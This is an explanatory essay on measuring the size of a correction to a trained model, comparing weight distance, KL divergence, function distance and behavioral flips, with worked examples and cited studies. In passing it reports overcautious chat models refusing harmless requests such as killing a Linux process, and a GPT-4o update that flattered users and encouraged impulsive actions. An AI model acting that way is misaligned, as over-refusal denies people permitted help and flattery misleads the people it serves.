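# What should count as the smallest change when correcting a trained model's behavior

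## Correcting a model, and four ways to measure the size of the correction

A trained language model can do well on nearly everything its developers test and still have a flaw. It might give unsafe medical advice, repeat an outdated fact, or flatter people who would be better off hearing that they are wrong. Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually correct the one they have. They want to remove the flaw without changing anything else.

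The second wish is hard to state precisely. We can compare two versions of a model by the numbers stored inside them, by the probabilities they give to possible answers, by their raw outputs and internal computations, or by what they do on a list of test questions. Which of two corrections is smaller can depend on which comparison we use. The *original model* is the model before the correction, and the *corrected model* is the model after it. The *flaw* is the behavior that the correction ought to remove, including cases that nobody has listed.

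### How developers change a trained model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. We write θ₀ for the original model's weights and θ for the corrected model's. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written π₀(y|x) for the original model and π(y|x) for the corrected one. A model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, and a flaw is often that it gives a bad one too frequently.

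Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a modest amount of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes leading chat models as the product of many rounds of such training.

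Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns and the adapter has rank r, training adjusts r × (d_out + d_in) numbers instead of d_out × d_in. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

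Two further terms, model editing and unlearning, name goals that developers can pursue with several techniques. Model editing changes particular facts that a model has learned. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on model editing, gives the example of a model that completes "The marathon world record is held by" with Eliud Kipchoge. Once another runner breaks the record, that completion has to change, but most of the model's other knowledge should stay the same. Unlearning removes the influence of some data (the forget set) from a model while keeping the influence of the rest (the retain set).

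### Why people want the change to be small

Part of the reason to keep a correction small is that developers put a lot of effort into testing a model before release, and the results apply to that model. If the corrected model behaves identically outside the flaw, those results still hold, but otherwise nobody knows which ones do. Developers do check for such changes. After OpenAI added a safety feature for risks that become clear only over time, its internal testing found that responses in everyday chats "remained broadly comparable".

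Side effects are also hard to foresee. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company had expected to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each change had looked beneficial individually. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Once released, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

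In a second case, training aimed at a small part of a model's behavior changed other parts. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, and training applied the reward only to that personality. Yet as mentions of the creatures increased in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some of the resulting text then ended up in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

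### The problem as a constrained choice

Stated formally, the task is to choose, among all models without the flaw, the one nearest to the original:

minimize d(corrected, original), subject to: the corrected model does not have the flaw.

Here d is some measure of the size of the change. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, wrote the problem in this form for language models, with a divergence between output probabilities as d. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), a comparison of training methods, keeps the goal of satisfying the constraints while deviating as little as possible from the original model.

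The size of the change can instead be the constraint. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) minimize a loss on the new task, subject to a limit ε on how much the model's outputs change over a "preservation set" of inputs. The task can be learning a skill or unlearning some knowledge, and only the loss differs. In practice, many methods replace the hard limit with a penalty, minimizing the task loss plus λ times the change. RLHF usually works this way. In Lambert's description, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. The penalty is convenient, but Xiao and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses λ does not know how large a change (ε) it will produce until after training.

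None of these versions specifies d, and people sometimes choose whichever measure is practical to compute. Zhu and colleagues wanted to change some facts while limiting the increase in the model's loss on all the others. Enforcing that limit took too much computation, so they limited the distance between the old and new weights instead. This new limit needed careful tuning. If it was too tight, the model did not learn the new facts, and if it was too loose, accuracy on the unmodified facts fell almost to zero.

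### Four measures

*Weight distance* is how far the numbers inside the model have moved. The commonest version is the ordinary (L2) distance:

‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

Counting the changed weights, or taking the rank of the change as LoRA does, also belongs here. This is the only one of the four measures that requires no inputs. Each of the other three is an average over a chosen set of *reference inputs*.

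*KL divergence* compares output probabilities. The version that RLHF normally uses, reverse KL, is the average, over prompts x and over answers y drawn from the corrected model, of a log ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If every answer the corrected model gives is twice as probable as it was before the correction, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Swapping the two models gives forward KL, which can be very different. This is one reason KL is not a true distance, as Lambert notes, although practitioners call it one.

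*Function distance* skips the probabilities and compares the raw outputs f directly. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define it through the average squared difference:

average over x of |f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)|²

They proposed it because a change in the weights "might serve as a poor proxy for the change in the function". Representation distance uses the same formula but replaces the model's outputs with its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

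*Change in tested behavior* is the share of n reference inputs on which some check b gives a different result for the two models:

(number of inputs where b(corrected, x) ≠ b(original, x)) / n

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, uses a simple measure called flips for questions with right and wrong answers. It is the percentage of answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. If ten out of a hundred answers become incorrect and ten others become correct, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%.

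The same repair can look large by one of these measures and small by another. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) compares ways of repairing a classifier of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. A known flaw had cut the classifier's efficiency from 80% to 54%, and ordinary fine-tuning brought it back to 79%. Fine-tuning changed accuracy on unmodified jets by only 0.0001, but it left the outputs' response to physically meaningful changes in a jet at 0.90 of the original's, and the change to the weights had 63,240 free parameters.

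### A worked example

Suppose a chat model gives dangerous advice in 80% of its answers to questions about drug dosage, which make up 1% of its traffic. On any other question, it refuses to answer 1% of the time.

Correction A deletes the dangerous answers and rescales the safe ones so that their probabilities add up to one. Their combined probability rises from 0.2 to 1, so each becomes five times as probable. The reverse KL on dosage questions is therefore ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Nothing changes on other questions, so the average over traffic is 0.01 × 1.61 ≈ 0.016 nats.

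Correction B does the same to dosage questions, but it also makes the model more timid everywhere else, where refusals rise from 1% to 10%. On those questions the reverse KL is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144 nats,

which adds about 0.14 nats to the average. In 10,000 messages, each correction prevents about 80 dangerous answers. Correction B also produces roughly 890 refusals that nobody wanted.

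| | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL on dosage questions | 1.61 nats | 1.61 nats |
| Reverse KL on all other questions | 0 | 0.144 nats |
| Reverse KL averaged over traffic | 0.016 nats | 0.159 nats |
| Prompts whose likeliest kind of answer changes | 1% | 1% |

Averaged over traffic, reverse KL makes B about ten times as large as A, which seems right. But this result depends on the reference inputs. A developer who measured only on dosage questions, perhaps because those were the ones in the bug report, would find that the two corrections are the same size. The result also depends on d. The last row of the table counts prompts on which the most probable kind of answer changes, and the two corrections have equal counts because an ordinary answer is still by far the most likely response to an ordinary question. The example doesn't determine weight distance, so either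 correction could have moved the weights further.

The definition of the flaw matters just as much. If "without the flaw" means that the model never gives dangerous dosage advice, then Correction A is the exact solution under reverse KL. Khalifa and colleagues show that when every output has to meet a requirement, the nearest distribution is the original with the violating outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Any other model that meets the requirement has a divergence from the original of ln 5 plus its own divergence from Correction A. For example, a model that refused every dosage question would also be free of the flaw. If the original refused 1% of them, the refusing model's divergence from it would be ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, of which 3.00 are unnecessary.

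Khalifa and colleagues also allow requirements on averages, such as that half of all outputs mention a woman. A developer could similarly settle for making dangerous advice less common. On dosage questions, lowering the rate from 80% to 40% takes a change of only 0.38 nats, while lowering it to 5% takes 1.34. The minimum change therefore depends on how the developer defines success.

For facts, a definition of the smallest change may not exist. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect editing to belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how to take in new information while giving up as little as possible of what one believed. They ask what a model should conclude after an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could now be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is unclear what probability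 the edited model should give each option. Choosing the smallest change requires a way to rank these options, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Correcting a dangerous dosage is easier, though someone still has to decide whether a vague answer counts as a correction.

### When the flaw is rare

If the flaw occurred on one prompt in 100,000 and everything else about Correction A were unchanged, the divergence on the affected prompts would still be 1.61 nats, but the average over all traffic would be about 0.000016 nats.

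This helps the person making the correction, since a penalty on average KL will hardly hinder the fix, but it will hardly hinder new flaws either. Suppose the correction also breaks another, equally rare kind of prompt, so that dangerous answers there go from 1% to 80%. The KL is then about 3.2 nats on those prompts but only 0.00003 nats on average. A limit of 0.001 nats on the average change, a sixteenth of the change from Correction A in the first version of the example, would allow about thirty new flaws of this kind.

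Small samples of reference inputs make this problem worse because they can easily miss rare prompts altogether. Xiao and colleagues used a preservation set of 256 examples of web text in their experiments on mathematics and code. A random sample of 256 prompts from the traffic in the example would have about a quarter of one percent chance of including even one of the rare kind.

Real flaws can be nearly this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to handle these messages better, and the share of responses that met its standards rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. Even if the improvement had been that large on every message with these signs, the shift in compliance alone would come to about 0.95 nats on those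 messages and 0.0001 nats averaged over all messages. Besides measuring ordinary usage, OpenAI built separate tests from hard cases, but it says the error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

An average can also mislead, though less severely, when a change falls on a few tokens within each answer. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and counted how often the most probable next token changed. On school mathematics problems, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence, a given KL meant fewer changed tokens than on ordinary text. When pairs of copies were compared across different models and texts, and their rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 11% of cases. These copies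 were not made to correct a flaw, but KL is averaged in the same way when it measures a correction, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between KL figures from different reference inputs.

### Whether the original deserves to be preserved

Everything so far treats the original model as the standard, so any change beyond removing the flaw counts against the correction. That is reasonable if the original is good in most respects and its developers know where it is bad. The goblins are a small counterexample, because a developer who corrected an unrelated fault in GPT-5.4 and kept everything else as close as possible would have preserved them, along with any other habits nobody had yet noticed. With the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI first changed the instructions that accompany every conversation and then went back to an earlier version, in effect choosing a different original rather than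 trying to stay close to the released model.

Lambert describes how some chat models of 2023 refused harmless requests because of single words. Asked how to "kill" a Linux process, one declined to help harm a process "or any other living being". Much fine-tuning today starts from models that have already been through extensive RLHF, and Lambert warns that these can be much harder to change, including when the problem is over-refusal. For this type of behavior, Lambert says it is often best to return to the base model, from the end of pretraining, and steer from there. The result could be far from the original chat model by any of the four measures.

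## The case for changing the weights least

Weight distance needs no reference inputs, so it avoids the problem of samples that miss rare prompts. A developer can compute it exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other, without running either model.

In a simple model, a small weight distance also limits the change on every possible input. Suppose the model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results, so that f(x) = θ·x. If a correction changes the weights by Δ = θ − θ₀, the output changes by Δ·x, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

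|Δ·x| ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖x‖.

If the weights of a linear model move by 0.01, the output for an input of length 10 can't change by more than 0.1, however rare that input is. The other three measures give no such bound for inputs outside the reference set. Similar bounds exist for deep networks, but they multiply a factor for each layer and are usually far too loose to be useful.

### Penalties and hard limits

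The simplest way to use weight distance is to add it to the training loss:

task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In 2018, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed a penalty for image classifiers that pulls weights toward their original values, whereas ordinary weight decay, a common penalty in training, pulls them toward zero. They called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point".

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. After each training step, their algorithm checks how far each layer's weight matrix W has moved from its starting value W₀. If the distance is more than a limit γ, the algorithm pulls the matrix straight back to the boundary:

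W ← W₀ + γ(W − W₀) / ‖W − W₀‖

They fine-tuned two image classifiers on seven datasets. One, ResNet-101, recognized aircraft with 51.8% accuracy without a penalty or limit, 60.2% with the L2-SP penalty, and 69.6% with a hard limit on the same distance. A hard limit on a different distance, the largest total change in any row of the matrix, raised accuracy to 72.0%. L2-SP beat the matching hard limit on some datasets, but the hard limits did better on average.

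Gouk and colleagues also proved generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Let Dⱼ be how far layer j may move, Bⱼ how large its weights may be, and m the number of training examples. Apart from a small statistical term, the gap is at most proportional to

(Σ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) × (Π 2Bⱼ) / √m.

Halving every Dⱼ therefore halves the bound. One version of the bound doesn't include the number of weights, which makes it attractive for very large models. But the bounds the researchers computed for a small trained network were too loose to guarantee anything about its performance.

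The experiments measured accuracy only on the kind of data used for fine-tuning, and didn't check what else the classifiers could still do. They are good evidence that staying close to the original weights helps a model learn from few examples, but they don't show whether it protects other behavior.

### Repairs that are provably minimal

The smallest correction can sometimes be computed exactly when its size is measured by weight distance. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) starts from a list of inputs and, for each one, linear inequalities that the output must satisfy, such as that the score for "squirrel" must be higher than every other score. A repair is a network that satisfies all the inequalities. A *minimal repair* is one whose weights differ least from the original's, by some chosen measure such as the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm). A *minimal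 layer repair* is the smallest among repairs that change only one given layer.

Even the one-layer problem is hard for an ordinary network, because each weight affects both how steeply a unit's output changes and where the unit switches on. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. In a unit that computes ReLU(x − 1), changing the weight on x from 1 to 2 makes the output rise more steeply, but it also makes the unit switch on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. The formula for the network's output changes each time a unit switches on or off, so the effect of a weight change is not linear.

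Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two jobs by making two copies of the network. The first copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second, the value channel, uses that on–off pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy. Before the repair, the pair behaves exactly like the original network. Since the repair can't change the pattern for a given input, the output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the value channel. Finding the smallest change that satisfies the inequalities is then a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve exactly.

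In one of their examples, a tiny network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired network has to output something between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. In terms of the changes to three first-layer weights, the requirements are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The smallest solution by the L1 norm is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. It moves the outputs to −0.8 and −0.2, the nearest values allowed.

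If the program has a solution, the repaired network provably meets every requirement, and no smaller change to that layer of the value channel would be enough. If it has no solution, no repair of that layer exists. For networks made of ReLU units, the method also handles infinite sets of inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and a foggy one. The output is linear within each piece of the line where the units' on–off pattern stays the same, so checking its endpoints is enough.

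The proof doesn't cover behavior on other inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to measure it. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, using 752 photographs that it mostly got wrong. After the best one-layer repair, the network classified all 752 correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points. Two versions of fine-tuning, which could change every layer, lowered that accuracy by 13.4 and 15.4 points. But in a run with 400 photographs, repairing an early layer could do much more damage than repairing a late one, even though each repair was minimal for its layer.

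Results on two other networks were mixed. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe cases that were not on the list and broke none of the 5,466 correct cases in the test, while fine-tuning broke 650. On handwritten digits obscured by fog, a repair based on 100 digits lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 points and raised it on new foggy ones by 42.9. Fine-tuning did much more damage with one learning rate, but with another it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points and raised it on foggy ones by 60.0. Compared with that second fine-tuning run, the smaller repair did slightly less damage but fixed considerably less of the flaw.

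These methods are hard to scale to language models. The linear program has a variable for every weight in the layer, so a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need 16.8 million variables. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) describes a more ambitious search, which uses a logic solver to change only a few weights while keeping the classifier's decision boundaries similar, but it handles at most a few hundred weights.

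### Changing few weights, or few directions

Another option is to limit how many weights change, or to limit the rank of the change, as LoRA does. Either kind of correction takes little storage and is easy to undo. But a change can be very small by one measure and as large as possible by the other. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adding 0.001 to every entry on the diagonal changes 0.02% of the weights, but the change has the highest possible rank, 4,096. Adding 0.001 to every entry in the matrix changes all 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank 1.

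Reinforcement learning seems to change relatively few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, although the changes to most matrices had nearly full rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two further experiments, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models. They suggested that changing fewer weights might be why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better. If so, the number of changed weights would be a useful measure of a correction's size.

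But the models were stored in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Rounding wipes out a single step of 0.000001. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

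Most training setups keep a float32 master copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 for computation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small steps add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes, but are permanently lost if there is no master copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies of a 30-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning and found that a typical update changed over 99.4% of the master weights but less than 1% of the bfloat16 weights.

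Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that the training software they studied already accumulates its updates in float32. They also used a more careful test of whether a weight had changed, because Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which can be real changes in very small weights. By the new test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning did. Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights. In one layer, of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They suggest that reinforcement learning consistently makes only tiny changes in some parts of a model, and that rounding then hides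 them. Consistent with this, most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

Rounding also hides changes in other kinds of training. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, cites a study of small language models in which 77% to 98% of bfloat16 weights never changed during full fine-tuning. It also cites a robot model that scored 10 when trained entirely in bfloat16 and 90 with float32 or mixed precision, so losing updates to rounding can greatly reduce performance.

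Many of the weights in a model released after reinforcement learning are the same as before. But how many depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate, so the count is a poor measure of how much a correction changed. Shenfeld and colleagues got the same performance without sparse updates, so sparsity probably isn't why reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other behavior so little.

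### Different weights, same function

A more basic objection to weight distance is that people care about what a model does, and the same weight change can have very different effects. In a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, the pairs (a, b) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are about 99 apart in L2 distance, but both give f(x) = x. Adding 0.01 to b is an equally small L2 change in both cases, but it increases the first model's output by 1%, to 1.01x, and the second's by 100%, to 2x.

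Real networks can also compute the same function with different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. L2 distance also treats a model's sensitive and insensitive weights alike. This problem remains even if, as a supporter of weight distance could argue, the alternative weights don't matter because a developer has only one original model.

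Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, give an example in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 fixes one input and breaks another. The numbers printed in the paper don't produce this result, but they do if we transpose the second weight matrix and change the second input from (100, 20) to (100, 2). The network then computes

h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2), h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)

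and gives class 0 a score of 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2 and class 1 a score of h₁ − h₂ − 1. The higher score wins.

| Input | Correct class | Scores with weight 0.01 | Scores with weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 0 | 0.80 and 1.00 (wrong) | 0.94 and 0.93 (right) |
| (100, 2) | 1 | 16.68 and 18.31 (right) | 18.68 and 17.31 (wrong) |

The changed weight multiplies x₁, so its effect is much greater when x₁ is 100 than when it is 9. Majd and colleagues conclude that a repair should also keep the loss on the original training data low. Their method minimizes that loss plus the largest change to any weight, while meeting the repair's requirements.

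### Why a small change can spread

The examples above may not just be unlucky cases, because Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions, even when the weights hardly change.

The linear model f(x) = θ·x shows why. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on m examples, the rows of a matrix X, and wants the output on example i to change by rᵢ. The weight change Δ must then satisfy XΔ = r. With more weights than examples, there are usually many solutions, and minimizing weight distance selects the one with the smallest L2 norm. Gradient descent on the squared error finds the same solution, because each step adds a combination of the examples to the weights.

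To measure spillover, take half the average squared change in output over some other set of inputs:

spillover = ½ × average of (Δ·x)² = ½ΔᵀKΔ, where K is the average of xxᵀ.

Next, consider every direction v that is a combination of the fine-tuning examples, and let γ² be the smallest value of vᵀKv/‖v‖² among them. The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, is large if moving the weights in any of these directions noticeably changes the outputs on the other inputs. Since Δ is itself such a combination, ΔᵀKΔ is at least γ²‖Δ‖². And Δ can't be arbitrarily short, because it has to produce the requested changes. If σ is the most that X can stretch any vector, then ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ. Together these give

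spillover ≥ ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

For instance, suppose the only fine-tuning example is (1, 0) and its output has to rise by 1. The smallest correction is Δ = (1, 0), which raises the output for (3, 4) by 3, three times as much as for the example, even though the two inputs are far apart.

For a nonlinear network, the theorem replaces each input with the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights, which describes how the output responds to small weight changes. Combinations of these gradients at the fine-tuning examples form the "tangent space". The proof requires the weights to move only a little, so that the network stays approximately linear in them. Keeping the movement small therefore does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

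Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with linear models, two-layer networks and a model with a single attention layer. They changed the labels of a few examples from one group of inputs and measured the spillover to another group. As they increased the number of directions the groups shared from none to all six, average spillover rose from about 0.003 to 0.156 in the linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model. An L2 penalty toward the starting weights substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover stayed large when the groups shared many directions.

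The theorem applies to squared loss, which is not the usual loss for language models. It also assumes few fine-tuning examples. Because γ depends on the least responsive direction, adding examples can lower it but never raise it, and a lower γ weakens the guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the mechanism in real language models will take more detailed experiments. Their definition of spillover also includes any change on the other inputs, even when those inputs are further cases of the flaw and a developer would want the correction to spread to them.

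### Weighting the distance

In the example with (1, 0) and (3, 4), Δ = (1, −0.75) is a better correction. It also raises the first output by 1, but it leaves the second unchanged. Its length is 1.25, which is 25% more than that of the smallest correction. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers plain gradient descent, which would not find this correction. A developer could find it by minimizing ΔᵀKΔ, a distance that weights some directions more heavily than others.

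Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a similar idea to reduce forgetting. It estimates how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each weight, and penalizes changes more heavily for weights that affect those probabilities more. Shenfeld and colleagues note that EWC can be seen as approximately minimizing KL divergence.

To see why, write g for the gradient of ln π(y|x) with respect to the weights, and H for the matrix of its second derivatives, both at θ₀. For a small weight change,

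ln π(y|x) ≈ ln π₀(y|x) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Forward KL is the average of ln π₀(y|x) − ln π(y|x) over answers drawn from the original model. Writing E for that average,

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ −E[g]ᵀΔ − ½ΔᵀE[H]Δ.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the weights are. Differentiating that fact once gives E[g] = 0, and differentiating it twice gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. The first term disappears, and what remains is

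KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[ggᵀ].

F, which is also averaged over prompts, is the Fisher information matrix. Reverse KL has the same approximation and differs from forward KL only in smaller terms. If the model's output is a number with normally distributed noise of variance 1, F equals K, and the formula gives exactly the spillover in the linear model.

Fisher weighting largely answers the objection about abx. With the same kind of noise, the entry of F for b is a²x², which is x² for the pair (1, 1) and 10,000x² for (100, 0.01). Fisher-weighted distance is the square root of ΔᵀFΔ, so the step of 0.01 in b is 100 times as long in the second model, where it changes the output by 100% rather than 1%.

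The approximation fails when the behavior changes a lot. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that a model refuses an ordinary question, and the model refuses 1% of the time. Then F is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

| Refusal rate | ½ΔᵀFΔ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.1% | 0.000046 | 0.000047 | 0.000049 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.144 |

The second row is the unwanted timidity of Correction B in the earlier example, where the formula gives only a fifth of the true reverse KL. The error is much worse for behavior that the original model almost never shows. If the refusal rate rises from one in a million to one in two, the formula gives about 0.0001 nats, while forward KL is 0.69 and reverse KL is 6.2. When a behavior is that rare, F is close to zero, so the penalty does little to prevent weight changes that would make it common.

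EWC makes a further approximation. For a model with a billion weights, F would have a billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

The diagonal penalty ignores how changes to different weights combine. In the abx model at a = b = 1, raising both weights by 0.01 changes the output by about 2%, while raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes it by only 0.01%. The penalty is the same in both cases. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting only weakly, though they did not isolate the reason.

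Using F also gives up the main advantage of weight distance, because F is an average over prompts that somebody has to choose. If the set leaves out a kind of prompt, weights that matter only for that kind can change without penalty. A developer who has a set of prompts could instead measure KL on it directly and avoid the approximation. The Fisher version does save computation during training, because the developer can calculate F once from the original model and then no longer needs the prompts.

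## The case for changing the output probabilities least

People who use a model see its answers but not its weights. KL divergence measures how much a correction changes the probabilities of those answers, so it ignores differences that no user could notice. If two language models have different weights but compute the same function, like the two versions of abx in the earlier example, the KL divergence between them is zero.

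### A limit on the change in any score

Suppose someone grades every answer between 0 and 1, by any rule they like. The correction can't change the average grade by more than the *total variation distance*,

TV = ½ Σ |π(y|x) − π₀(y|x)|,

which is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. The change is largest if the rule gives 1 to every answer that became more likely and 0 to all the rest. Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats and in either direction. Therefore

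|average score after − average score before| ≤ √(KL/2).

The bound also holds for averages over many prompts. If the average KL is 0.02 nats, no such score can change by more than 10 percentage points, and if it is 0.0002 nats, none can change by more than one point. The best argument for KL is that this bound covers tests nobody has written yet. For example, it limits how much more often the model can mention goblins, even if the developer never thought to count them.

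The bound holds only when the KL and the score are averaged over the same prompts, so a small KL on dosage questions guarantees nothing about the score on recipes. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version of the bound that is twice as loose and use it to explain why models that drift further from the original forget more. Their theorem averages KL over the prompts of the held-out tests, but their experiments measured it on prompts from the new task, so the theorem doesn't explain the correlation they found.

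The bound is also weak for long answers. The KL for a whole answer is the sum of the expected KL at each token, and once it reaches 2 nats the bound is 1, which holds for any score regardless of the KL. Most of the fine-tuning runs in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) stayed within 0.3 nats per token. At 0.3 nats per token, a seven-token answer exceeds 2 nats.

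A large KL divergence also doesn't imply that anything important has changed. Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers with "Sure" and 1% with "Certainly", and a correction swaps the two rates. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 4.5 nats, although hardly any user would care about the change.

### The nearest model without the bad answers

Mathematicians call a change like Correction A *conditioning*, and a short proof shows why it is the smallest possible in reverse KL. Let S be the set of acceptable answers, π₀(S) their combined probability in the original model, and π₀(·|S) the original model conditioned on giving one of them. For any model q that gives only acceptable answers, Shenfeld and colleagues show that

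KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀(·|S)) − ln π₀(S).

The last term is the same for every q. The other term is zero if q is the conditioned model and positive otherwise, so conditioning is the only solution.

For example, suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.5, good answer A with probability 0.3 and good answer B with probability 0.2. The table shows two ways to remove the bad answer.

| | Bad | A | B | Total variation | Reverse KL |
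|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Conditioning | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats |
| All freed probability to B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.88 nats |

Total variation is the same however we divide the freed probability, as long as neither good answer becomes less likely, so it gives no reason to prefer either correction. Reverse KL is smallest for conditioning, which keeps A and B in their original ratio of 3 to 2. This is a sensible default for a developer who knows only that one answer is bad. If B is better than A, the developer has to add that to the definition of success.

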